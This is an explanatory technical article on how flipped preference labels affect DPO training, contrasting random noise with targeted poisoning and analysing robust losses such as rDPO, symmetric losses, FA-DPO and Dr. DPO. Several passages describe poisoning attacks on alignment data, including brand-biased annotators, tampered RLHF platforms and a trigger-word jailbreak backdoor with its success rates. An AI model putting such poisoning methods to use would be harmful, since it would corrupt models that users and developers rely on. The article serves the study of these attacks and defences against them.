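# Random label noise versus targeted poisoning of preference data for robust losses

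## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and what one flipped label does

Preference tuning is a late stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the better one. Some of those labels are wrong, and researchers have designed several training losses that tolerate labels reversed at random. These losses do not necessarily resist an adversary who chooses which labels to reverse in order to implant a behavior. The reasons start with the effect of a single wrong label.

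### Who labels the pairs

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label saying which one the labeler preferred. The labeler is classically a paid worker. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic showed crowdworkers two responses and asked them to choose the more helpful and honest one. Workers who were trying to provoke bad behavior chose the more harmful one instead. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

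Other datasets are built without anyone comparing two texts side by side. Stanford's Human Preferences dataset infers 385,000 labels from votes on Reddit. Older comments collect more votes because more people see them, so the dataset counts a later comment as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one.

AI models now do much of the labeling. For the Japanese LLM-jp-4 models, the developers sampled four responses to each prompt and had another model, gpt-oss-120b, score them, for most prompts on helpfulness from 1 to 10 (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). The top and bottom responses became a pair if the top one scored above 6 and the gap was at least 2 points. This gave about 155,000 pairs for the smaller of two models. At the video platform Bilibili, a reward model scored the writing samples, and people built the instruction-following pairs by hand (Li, Zhang and colleagues,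 *Index SLM Technical Report*, 2026). In the safety pairs the preferred response was always a refusal, so the way the team built each pair determined its label.

Each of these methods produces errors. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to annotator disagreement, pairs that are hard to tell apart, and plain mistakes. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites reports that more than 25 percent of the feedback in Anthropic's public preference data is inconsistent.

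A flip reverses the preference label and leaves the prompt and both responses unchanged. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) write the label as +1 or −1 in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, so a flip changes its sign.

### From rewards to the DPO loss

To learn from labels, a training method needs some account of how they come about. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results. It assigns each response y to a prompt x a hidden reward r(x, y), and it makes the chance of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards:

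P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two responses have equal rewards, the model gives each an even chance of being preferred. The higher-reward response is preferred 73 percent of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 98 percent when they differ by 4. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities. Under this model, even a careful, honest labeler prefers the lower-reward response 27 percent of the time at a difference of 1, so a surprising label is not always a flipped one.

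Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way to use preference pairs, first fits a separate reward model to the pairs. It then trains the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

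Their derivation begins with the known solution of the RLHF problem. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best model gives response y the probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

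Z(x) is very hard to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only a difference of rewards, so Z(x) cancels. Write y_w for the response labeled as preferred (the "winner") and y_l for the other one. The difference of rewards is then the margin:

z = β ( log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

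The probability of the label on record is σ(z), and the DPO loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(z)

averaged over the dataset. Making this loss small means making the recorded labels as probable as possible, whether or not they are right.

The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the language model as it stood when DPO began, after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. The LLM-jp-4 developers set theirs up this way. At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so every pair has a margin of exactly zero, even if the starting model already heavily favored one response. The margin therefore measures how far training has moved the model toward the response labeled as preferred, and it is positive when that response has gained probability relative to the other.

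Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) describe the two extremes of β in *Provably Robust DPO*. As β shrinks toward zero, the ideal model puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, and as β grows without limit, the ideal model becomes the reference model. LLM-jp-4 used a β of 0.5 and Bilibili's model used 0.1.

The meaning of a margin depends on β. At β = 0.5, a margin of 4 requires the ratio between the two responses' probabilities to grow by a factor of e^8, or about 3,000. At β = 0.1 the factor is e^40. Such a large factor is plausible because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Spread over two responses of 200 tokens each, it changes the probability of each token by roughly 10 percent.

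### How hard one pair pulls

Training lowers the loss by small steps along its gradient, so the effect of a pair depends on the slope of its loss. Since −log σ(z) equals log(1 + e^(−z)), its derivative with respect to z is

−e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z)) = −1 / (1 + e^z) = −σ(−z)

By the chain rule, the pair's gradient with respect to the model's parameters is −σ(−z) times the gradient of the margin. The gradient of the margin sets the direction of the update, which pushes the preferred response up and the other down. The factor σ(−z), the influence weight of plain DPO, sets its strength. This factor is also the probability of the opposite label under the Bradley–Terry model, so a pair has more influence when the current model makes its label less probable.

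Every pair starts with weight σ(0) = 1/2, and *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) proves that the weight then falls steadily as the margin rises. This is useful when labels are correct, because pairs that the model already ranks well have little effect on training. Rafailov and colleagues also found that a version of the loss without the weight could make the language model degenerate.

The same mechanism works in reverse when a label is wrong. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the prompt is about the capital of Australia. The preferred response names Canberra and adds that it was a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne, and the rejected response names Sydney because it is the largest city. Suppose training has brought this pair to a margin of 4. Its influence weight is σ(−4) = 0.018, so it has almost stopped affecting the model.

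If someone reverses the label, the two responses trade places in the formula for z, and the margin of the same model on the same texts becomes −4. The weight is then σ(4) = 0.982, so the pull is now toward Sydney and about 55 times as strong as the pull of the correct label. The update raises the probability of the whole Sydney answer and lowers that of the whole Canberra answer, including its accurate remark about the compromise.

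The ratio between the two weights is always e^z, so it depends heavily on how much the model has already learned:

| Margin under the correct label | Weight of the correct label | Weight after a flip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 55 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 403 |

At the start of training, a wrong label therefore produces no larger a gradient than a correct one. Its gradient becomes larger than that of a correct label as the model learns the pattern that the wrong label contradicts. If a dataset held many near-copies of the Canberra pair, one flipped label for every 55 correct ones would be enough to stop the margin from rising past 4.

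The weight can never exceed 1, but Fujisawa and colleagues proved that a flipped pair's effect on the model under DPO does not fade to zero, however strongly the model contradicts the label. Much of the work on robust losses changes how the weight varies with the strength of that contradiction.

### The log-linear policy

Proofs about flips rarely deal with a full neural network. Most of them use a log-linear policy, a simplified model in which

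π(y|x) = exp(θ · ψ(x, y)) / Σ exp(θ · ψ(x, y′))

with the sum running over all possible responses y′. Here ψ(x, y) is a fixed list of numbers, the features, that describes a prompt together with a response, and θ is a list of adjustable weights. Chowdhury and colleagues connect this to real systems as follows: remove the last layer of a language model, take the output of the remaining layers as the features, and treat the weights of the last layer as θ.

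The normalizing sums cancel in the margin, just as Z(x) did, and what remains is a straight-line function of θ:

z = β (θ · v − b)

The vector v is the features of the preferred response minus those of the other response, and b is a constant that comes from the reference model. The loss is therefore convex in θ, and with a small quadratic penalty added it has exactly one minimum. Each set of labels then determines a single model, so we can ask how far a given set of flips moves it.

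Second, a flip changes the pair's gradient by the same amount at every stage of training. The gradient is −βσ(−z)v before the flip and +βσ(z)v after it, and the difference is βv because σ(z) and σ(−z) add up to 1. In the Canberra example, the flip removes a pull of 0.018 and adds an opposite pull of 0.982. On a pair at margin zero, it removes 0.5 and adds 0.5 in the opposite direction. The total change in both cases is one unit along v, and anyone who has the features can compute it before training starts. Yang, Xu and Lai proved this identity and built their attack on it.

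In a full network the difference still has an exact formula, but the direction corresponding to v shifts as the parameters change. A theorem about log-linear policies in effect covers only tuning the last layer, whereas DPO usually changes the earlier layers too, and with them the features. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) makes the same simplification to count how many new pairs an attacker must add to a dataset, which is a different attack from flipping existing labels.

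### Random flips and chosen flips

Random flips don't depend on what the pairs contain. For example, a distracted annotator might click the left-hand button when she meant to click the right-hand one. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) names distraction as one source of wrong labels, alongside malicious changes.

In targeted poisoning, an adversary chooses which pairs to flip. For example, an annotator with a stake in a phone brand might label honestly but mark the praise as better whenever one response criticizes the brand and the other praises it. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) studies this type of attacker, who can change labels and nothing else, and describes it as arguably the most realistic threat. An attacker may not need a labeling job. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single ordinary user, with only prompts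 and upvotes or downvotes, could change a model's behavior for everyone. That user also wrote the prompts, which gives more freedom than flipping labels on pairs someone else assembled.

A single random flip is indistinguishable from a single targeted one, because both reverse a label and the DPO loss gives both the same weight at the same margin. They differ in how their effects add up. In the log-linear setting, a set of flips changes the gradient by β times the sum of their v vectors. Random flips are a fair sample of the dataset, so their sum points roughly opposite to the average direction of training, and they mainly weaken the intended effect. An adversary can choose pairs whose vectors align, so that the sum points in whatever direction the available pairs allow.

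Most robust variants of DPO address random label noise. Chowdhury and colleagues, for instance, assume that each label flips with the same known probability. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) point out in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that existing robust methods mainly address random noise or a shift in the distribution of preferences, and they aim to defend against deliberate flips.

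## Random, instance-dependent and chosen flips as models of corruption

Statisticians have defined several models of corruption, ranging from random flips to chosen flips. The models differ in who picks the affected pairs, what they may change and what they know. These differences determine how much a training method can still recover. The table restates five models for preference pairs, roughly from weakest to strongest.

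| Model | Who picks the pairs | What may change | What the adversary knows | What an estimator can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance, with equal odds for every pair | The label | There is no adversary | The right preference for every kind of pair, given enough data |
| Massart noise | Chance offers some pairs, and an adversary decides which of those to flip | The label | What the pairs contain, but not which ones chance will offer | The right preference in principle, though fast algorithms can fall short |
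| Huber contamination | Chance decides how many pairs come from the adversary's source | New pairs with any text and label | The honest distribution, but not the sample drawn from it | An approximation whose error stops shrinking as data grows |
| Chosen flips | The adversary | Up to K labels | The dataset, and often the features and the training method | A model within a bounded distance of the one that clean labels would give |
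| Chosen edits and additions | The adversary | Labels and texts in a fraction of the pairs | The dataset and the training method | An approximation that worsens as the fraction grows |

The order is only rough because a Huber adversary can write whole preference pairs, which an adversary limited to flipping labels cannot do, but must do so without seeing the data.

### Fixed and varying flip rates

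Under random classification noise, each label flips independently with the same probability ε, which is below one half. Suppose a share p of honest labelers would prefer response A to response B. *When Human Preferences Flip* gives the share of labels that favor A after the flips:

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Subtracting one half from both sides and rearranging gives

p′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

The flips multiply A's lead by 1 − 2ε but never put B ahead. With p = 0.73 and ε = 0.2, A's share falls to 0.638, which leaves 60 percent of the original lead, and detecting it takes roughly 2.8 times as many labels. Anyone who knows ε can invert the formula to recover p.

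Massart noise lets the flip rate differ from pair to pair, up to a ceiling η below one half. The label on a long, tedious pair might flip 30 percent of the time, and the label on an obvious pair never. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) describes an equivalent model, dating from 1988, in which an adversary controls a random share η of the labels and decides which of them to flip. For every kind of pair, the right response is still preferred more often than the wrong one, but its margin shrinks by a factor that varies with the kind of pair.

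This uneven shrinkage would do little harm to a model that treated every kind of pair separately. A log-linear policy uses one set of weights for all pairs, so it has to trade off errors on one kind against errors on another, and the distorted leads can skew that tradeoff. Theorists call its decision rule a halfspace, because the preferred response depends on which side of a plane the vector v falls. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) gives evidence that a broad family of fast algorithms cannot guarantee an error below η, even if very few labels flip at that rate. For example, if 1 percent of pairs flipped 30 percent of the time and the rest never did, the best halfspace would disagree with 0.3 percent of the labels, but an algorithm in this family could guarantee only about 30 percent error. This is a worst-case result, and an ordinary dataset may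 be much easier.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues found an algorithm for Massart noise that reaches an error of about η with as many examples as the best methods need under a fixed flip rate. Earlier methods for Massart noise needed far more, even though such noise can only lower the flip rates below η. They suspect that the most efficient algorithms depended on the rate being the same everywhere.

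### Adversaries who choose the data

In Huber contamination, each example has probability ε of coming from a distribution that the adversary picks, and is otherwise clean. The number of bad examples is therefore random, and *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) contrasts this with stronger models that set a firm limit. With 100,000 pairs and ε at 2 percent, the adversary supplies 2,000 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of about 44.

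*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) uses the simplest example, estimating the center of a bell curve, to explain what can be recovered from corrupted data. The average fails because an adversary can move it arbitrarily far with one extreme value. The median misses the center by an amount on the order of 1/√n + ε, where n is the number of data points and ε is the contamination rate. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, which comes from the contamination. No method can improve on this error by more than a constant factor. The median's bound also holds against a stronger adversary who inspects the sample and replaces a fraction ε of it.

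Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) apply this stronger model to preference data in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, although they call it Huber contamination. Their attacker inspects the dataset and then alters the labels, the response features, or both in a fraction ε of the pairs. Their bounds on the loss of quality grow almost in proportion to ε if the pairs cover the space of possible behaviors evenly. With weaker kinds of coverage, the bounds grow with √ε or with its fourth root, ε^(1/4). At ε = 0.02 these factors are 0.14 and 0.38, so the bounds allow much more harm from the same fraction of corrupted pairs when coverage is weaker.

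Other attackers add preference pairs. Nika and colleagues assume an attacker can find a response that produces any desired difference in features. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) did something similar with real text, using a language model to write replies that resembled the preferred ones but praised or criticized a chosen entity, such as Coca Cola or Planned Parenthood.

In Yang and colleagues' paper on defending DPO, the adversary can only reverse labels, but can do so in any set of up to K pairs. The defender has the altered dataset and an upper limit on K, but doesn't know which pairs were flipped and has no clean labels. The defender aims to keep the trained model close to the one DPO would have learned from the clean labels, which may themselves contain honest mistakes.

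A guarantee that holds for any set of K flipped pairs also covers random flips, provided that no more than K occur. A guarantee for random flips may not cover an adversary, who can choose the pairs differently. However, the worst-case guarantee weakens as K grows, so it would be weak if K were large enough to include every honest error in a noisy dataset. For the corresponding classification problem, where an adversary corrupts an arbitrary fraction of the labels, *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019) cites proofs that even doing slightly better than guessing is computationally intractable on worst-case data, under standard conjectures.

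It is less clear how much an attacker gains from seeing the dataset. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that adversaries who add data gain almost no power from inspecting the sample first if the learner works from a random subset of a larger dataset. If something similar is true of flips, an annotator who knows to favor one brand loses little power by not seeing the full dataset.

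### When the majority label is wrong

Under a fixed flip rate or Massart noise, the majority label stays correct for every kind of pair, and enough data will reveal it. This guarantee fails once an adversary can concentrate the corruption. If someone flips most of the labels on pairs about one phone brand, the result is the same dataset that honest annotators with the opposite opinion of the brand would have produced. No method can tell these two situations apart from the dataset alone, even with more data collected in the same way.

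Chosen flips can also overturn a majority with fewer flips than random noise needs. Random flips affect labels on both sides, so their rate must exceed one half to reverse the majority. An adversary can choose to flip only labels that agree with the majority. If 73 percent of the labels on a topic favor one answer, flipping 23 percent of that topic's labels in this way produces a tie.

Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, study how corrupted labels affect the prediction of a number from a list of features. If an adversary must choose the errors independently of the samples, the true relationship can be recovered even when most of the labels are wrong. If the errors can depend on the samples, some estimation error remains at any fixed fraction of corruption, however much data there is.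 Corruption does more damage to preference labels than to numbers, because a label with only two values carries no information once it is flipped half the time.

Malicious annotators sometimes do no more harm than random noise. *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (2016) models a crowd in which some annotators give the opposite answer to everyone else. If pairs are assigned to annotators at random, every pair is equally likely to be flipped, and an honest majority outvotes the malicious annotators. They would do more damage by labeling honestly on most topics and lying on one.

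*When Human Preferences Flip* tries to handle pairs whose flip rate exceeds one half. Its method estimates a flip rate for each pair, gives no weight to a pair at exactly one half, and can reverse the effect on training of a pair above it. This requires evidence about the flips beyond the majority, so the method uses response lengths, the responses' probability under the language model, and the margin. These features are reasonable signs that a pair is hard to judge, but none of them captures the topic, so a saboteur who flips easy pairs about one company may be hard to detect from them.

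Another option is to limit how many flips can affect any single response. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) ranks a set of responses after comparing every response with every other. The adversary can corrupt comparisons in any pattern, but only a small share of those involving each response. Under this cap, the algorithm recovers a nearly correct ranking. For the Bradley–Terry model, the cap is at best only about one in a thousand of each response's comparisons. The method also relies on redundancy that most language-model datasets lack. When a response appears in only one comparison, a single flip corrupts all the direct evidence about it.

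### What attackers want

Some attackers may only want to make a model worse. They can do this without knowing anything about the preference pairs, by flipping enough labels at random. *When Human Preferences Flip* cites a report that a 10 percent increase in the flip rate can lower a model's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins against a baseline, by 30 percent. Ordinary tests reveal this kind of damage.

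A more ambitious attacker wants the trained model to match a target policy, for example a model that is otherwise normal but recommends one company's products. In their paper on attacks, Yang and colleagues count such an attack as successful if the trained model's response probabilities are within a set distance of the target's. Their attacker knows the pairs, their features and the training method, but still cannot reach some targets, because flips only reverse the labels of pairs already in the dataset.

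The hardest goal to detect is a behavior that appears only under a trigger. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), the attacker wants the model to produce harmful answers when a secret word is in the prompt and to stay safe otherwise, so that nobody notices. This attacker is an annotator who writes the prompts and can therefore insert the word. An attacker who can only flip labels must use a phrase or topic that some prompts already contain as the trigger.

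### Who can reach the labels

An annotator usually only chooses between two responses written by a language model, so they can lie about their preference but cannot edit the text. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* contrasts this with the earlier fine-tuning stage, where people write example answers and can put anything into them. The restriction is looser when annotators also write the prompts, as they did for Anthropic's public data. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the responses.

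The best-documented recent case of trouble with annotators involves shortcuts rather than sabotage. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that OpenAI relies on thousands of contractors and that several lost their jobs for having AI do the work. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) put the workforce at more than 10,000 and described agencies auditing it for such shortcuts. If annotators secretly consult the same AI model, their labels will tend to be wrong on the same kinds of pairs. The flips then depend on the content and could outnumber the correct labels on some topics, even without an adversary.

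A large workforce limits the share of labels one person controls. If 10,000 people labeled equal numbers of pairs, each would control 0.01 percent. But a developer may have only a handful of people who can judge answers in a particular language or technical field, and one of them could control a large share of the labels there.

Attackers can gain access to more of the data by other routes. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a tampered training platform that finds the pairs on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of their labels before training the reward model, so the attacker never has to work as an annotator. Whoever publishes a preference dataset can change its texts as well as its labels. Where labels come from votes, as in the Reddit-based dataset from Stanford, outsiders could flip a label by voting before the dataset's builders collect the scores.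 Attackers can also use user ratings, as Hillel and colleagues showed with upvotes and downvotes.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to corrupt the data that models learn from. They are interested in training data generally, and preference labels are only a small part of it.

### Why the overall percentage says little

A corruption rate such as 2 percent doesn't show whether the flips are random, instance-dependent or chosen. In a dataset of 100,000 preference pairs, that rate means 2,000 flipped labels. If the flips are random, about 98 percent of the labels on every large topic remain unchanged. If an attacker chooses them, they could reverse every label on a topic with 2,000 pairs. Either way, the flips are hard to notice in a dataset where a quarter of the labels may be inconsistent for innocent reasons.

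Individual flips also vary in strength. Each one shifts a log-linear policy's gradient by βv, which is close to zero if the two responses have nearly the same features and has length at most 2β under the usual scaling of features. Two attacks with the same number of flips can therefore differ greatly in effect, even on the same topic.

In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, poisoning 0.5 percent of the data lowered the reward model's accuracy at picking out the safer response from 75 to 44 percent on prompts with the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts held up even with 10 percent of the data poisoned. They chose the poisoned pairs at random in most of their experiments, and choosing the most harmful conversations instead made little difference. They added the trigger to exactly the pairs they flipped, so every training pair that contained it had a reversed label, whatever percentage of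 the whole dataset was poisoned.

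## How robust losses cancel or discount random flips

Random flips at a fixed rate leave the majority label correct, so plain DPO can still recover the ranking of responses, but not the strength of the preference. If 73 percent of honest labelers favor a response, DPO trained on unlimited clean labels learns a margin of 1. Randomly flipping 20 percent of the labels cuts that share to 64 percent and the margin to 0.57. With limited data, a large network can also memorize individual wrong labels, and plain DPO makes this more likely because it gives more gradient weight to pairs that contradict the model more.

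rDPO subtracts the average effect of random flips, while symmetric losses need no correction because their shape makes the flips cancel. Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO give less weight to pairs whose labels are unlikely under the model. All of these methods make assumptions about where the flips fall, and an adversary can violate those assumptions.

### rDPO subtracts the average flip

Chowdhury and colleagues derived rDPO from an older correction for classifiers trained on noisy labels. Let ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) be the plain DPO loss. A flip turns the margin z into −z and therefore the loss ℓ(z) into ℓ(−z). For a known flip rate ε, rDPO replaces ℓ with

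ℓ_r(z) = [(1 − ε) ℓ(z) − ε ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why this works, take a pair whose margin under its clean label is z. With probability 1 − ε the label survives and the pair contributes ℓ_r(z). With probability ε it flips and the pair contributes ℓ_r(−z). The average contribution is

(1 − ε) ℓ_r(z) + ε ℓ_r(−z)

= [(1 − ε)² ℓ(z) − ε(1 − ε) ℓ(−z) + ε(1 − ε) ℓ(−z) − ε² ℓ(z)] / (1 − 2ε)

= [(1 − ε)² − ε²] ℓ(z) / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(z)

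The two terms containing ℓ(−z) cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. The average rDPO loss on flipped data therefore equals the DPO loss on clean data for any model parameters, so the same model minimizes both.

The influence weight shows how the cancellation happens. As *When Human Preferences Flip* notes, it is the weight of plain DPO plus a constant:

σ(−z) + ε / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.2, rDPO adds a constant of 1/3 to each pair's weight. At margin 4, this raises the weight of a correctly labeled pair from 0.018 under plain DPO to 0.351, and that of its flipped version from 0.982 to 1.315. Wrong labels therefore have more weight under rDPO, but correct labels gain the same constant and are four times as common, so on average they cancel the effect of the flips. The average weight, counting flipped pairs as negative, is 0.8 × 0.351 − 0.2 × 1.315 = 0.018, the same as for a clean label under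 plain DPO.

The cancellation needs many similar pairs, and it makes the gradient noisier. A flip changes the gradient of a pair's loss with respect to its margin by 1 under plain DPO and by 1 / (1 − 2ε) under rDPO, which is 1.7 at ε = 0.2 and 5 at ε = 0.4. A single pair in isolation gets no protection. As its margin z grows, its loss ℓ_r(z) approaches −εz / (1 − 2ε), which has no lower limit, so a network that can fit every pair separately can keep lowering its loss by fitting the wrong labels too.

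The developer must also set the right rate. Suppose the true rate is ε, the developer uses e, and a share p of honest labelers prefer one response. Setting the average gradient to zero shows that the model learns the probability

σ(z) = 1/2 + (p − 1/2)(1 − 2ε) / (1 − 2e)

When the assumed flip rate e equals the actual rate ε, the learned probability is p, so rDPO undoes the shrinkage that random flips cause. With p = 0.73, ε = 0.2 and e = 0.3, the model learns 0.845 and is overconfident. With p = 0.95 and the same rates, the formula gives 1.175. No probability can exceed 1, so the margin grows until training stops. Even if e matches the overall flip rate, the correction is wrong wherever the local rate differs, as it does when an adversary concentrates the flips.

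Two losses are called rDPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines rDPO as (1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε ℓ(−z), with a plus sign and no division. This is label smoothing, also called cDPO. Its influence weight is σ(−z) − ε, which reaches zero when the model gives the recorded label a probability of 1 − ε. Label smoothing limits overconfidence but doesn't undo flips. In the example with p = 0.73 and ε = 0.2, the model learns 0.58, which is further from the true value than the 0.64 it learns with plain DPO.

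### A flip rate for every pair

The loss from *When Human Preferences Flip*, called FA-DPO for "flipping-aware", drops the assumption of a single rate. It leaves the DPO loss alone and changes the predicted probability of the recorded label. If pair x flips at rate ε_x, the loss is

−log [(1 − ε_x) σ(z) + ε_x σ(−z)]

and its influence weight is

σ(−z) · (1 − 2ε_x) σ(z) / [(1 − 2ε_x) σ(z) + ε_x]

With ε_x = 0.2, a pair at margin −4 has a weight of 0.05, versus 0.98 under plain DPO. The robust loss discounts the pair because its label is more likely to come from a flip than from an honest preference.

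The method's two guarantees depend on each other. If the estimated flip rates are accurate, the loss has the same minimizer as clean training. If the language model already predicts honest preferences accurately, the estimated flip rates converge to the true ones. Neither is accurate at the start, so the developers first train the flip-rate estimator in a warmup, then alternate between updating it and the language model. In a test with 20 percent of labels flipped, the warmup raised accuracy at picking the preferred response from 85 to 98.6 percent.

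In the main experiments, a logistic model assigned each pair a flip probability based on response length, perplexity and margin, and the researchers flipped the pairs that scored above a threshold. With 40 percent of labels flipped in a cleaned-up version of Anthropic's data, FA-DPO kept 98.8 percent accuracy on the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia, while the best competing method fell to 62 percent. FA-DPO's estimator was also a logistic model, though it used only the length features, so it could nearly represent the form of the noise. Because the flips depended on the pair, these results don't show how the loss handles purely random flips.

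### Symmetric losses need no flip rate

A symmetric loss satisfies

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = C

for some constant C and every margin z. The sigmoid loss, ℓ(z) = σ(−z), is an example with C = 1. Plain DPO's loss isn't symmetric: ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is 1.39 at z = 0 and 4.04 at z = 4.

Random flips at rate ε turn the average loss on a pair into

(1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε ℓ(−z) = (1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε [C − ℓ(z)] = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(z) + εC

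Substituting C − ℓ(z) for ℓ(−z) leaves the clean loss, multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. Neither change moves the minimizer, so the developer doesn't need to know ε, as long as it is below one half.

The influence weight of the sigmoid loss is σ(z)σ(−z), which peaks at 0.25 when the margin is zero and is equal at z and −z. A correct label at margin 4 and its flipped version therefore both have weight 0.018. Under plain DPO, the correct label has weight 0.018 and the flipped one 0.982. Because the sigmoid loss weights both equally, random flips can only slow training.

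Losses with this robustness discard information about the strength of preferences. If a share p of labels favor a response, the average sigmoid loss at margin z is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)σ(−z), which keeps falling as z grows whenever p exceeds one half. A 51 percent majority and a 99 percent majority therefore both lead to an infinite margin if nothing else restrains the model. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that learning the ranking is enough. They prove that if a learned reward orders responses as the true reward does, the policy that maximizes it under the usual penalty earns more true reward than the reference model. The proof assumes unlimited data, and they leave flips that depend on the pair to future work.

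They also extend the argument to flip rates that differ by label. Suppose a label saying that the first response is better flips at rate ε₁, and a label saying that the second is better flips at rate ε₂. The margin changes sign when the two responses trade places, so anyone can swap a random half of the pairs, along with their labels, without changing the loss. Let π be the share of pairs in which the first response is truly better. Nishimori and colleagues conclude that the original flips are equivalent to flips at the single rate

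π ε₁ + (1 − π) ε₂

With π = 0.8, ε₁ = 0 and ε₂ = 0.5, for example, the equivalent rate is 0.1.

The conclusion holds only if the order of the responses carries no information about their content, a condition the lemma doesn't state. Suppose response A always comes first and 45 percent of honest labelers prefer it. If labels for A never flip and labels for B flip 40 percent of the time, the recorded share for A is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.67, and the wrong response wins. The formula gives an equivalent rate of 0.22, which would have left B ahead, because it averages over all pairs even though every flip favors A.

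If the two responses are shown in random order, an annotator who tends to click the left-hand button produces flips that cancel, because each response appears on the left half of the time. Nishimori and colleagues motivate their result with an annotator who favors GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality. That bias stays the same wherever the response appears on the screen, so neither random order nor a symmetric loss removes it.

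### Dr. DPO reweights the dataset

Dr. DPO, short for distributionally robust DPO, combines all pairs inside a logarithm:

loss = −τ log [average of exp(log σ(z) / τ)] = −τ log [average of σ(z)^(1/τ)]

Here τ is a temperature set by the developer. Differentiating the loss with respect to the margin of pair i, one of N pairs, gives −(1/N) wᵢ σ(−zᵢ), where

wᵢ = σ(zᵢ)^(1/τ) / [average of σ(z)^(1/τ) over the dataset]

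Dr. DPO multiplies plain DPO's influence weight σ(−zᵢ) by wᵢ. These multipliers average 1 over the dataset, so they shift influence from pairs with low probability under the model to pairs with high probability. As τ grows, they all approach 1 and the loss approaches plain DPO.

The formula equals the lowest value, over all reweightings of the dataset, of the average loss plus τ times a penalty for departing from equal weights. The method therefore trains on a favorable reweighting of the data, whereas robustness usually means preparing for the worst case. It works to the extent that the pairs it gives less weight are the mislabeled ones.

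At temperature τ = 1, the Dr. DPO loss is −log [average of σ(z)]. Because −log is strictly decreasing, minimizing this loss means maximizing the average of σ(z). Since σ(z) = 1 − σ(−z), that is the same as minimizing the average of σ(−z), which is the sigmoid loss. Dr. DPO at τ = 1 therefore has the same minimizers as the sigmoid loss and the same resistance to random flips.

For example, suppose 80 percent of pairs have margin 4 and the rest are flipped copies with margin −4. The average of σ(z) is 0.789, so the multiplier is 1.24 for the correct pairs and 0.023 for the flipped ones. Multiplying by σ(−z) gives every pair an influence of 0.022, so the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones four to one, as with the sigmoid loss.

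Higher temperatures give a compromise. If a kind of pair has a recorded share p′ for one response, setting the gradient to zero at τ > 1 gives

z = τ / (τ − 1) · log [p′ / (1 − p′)]

Plain DPO learns a margin equal to the logarithm, and Dr. DPO multiplies it by a factor greater than 1. In the earlier example, where random flips shrank a margin of 1 to 0.57, a temperature of τ = 2 raises it to 1.13. At τ = 1 or below, the margin again grows without limit.

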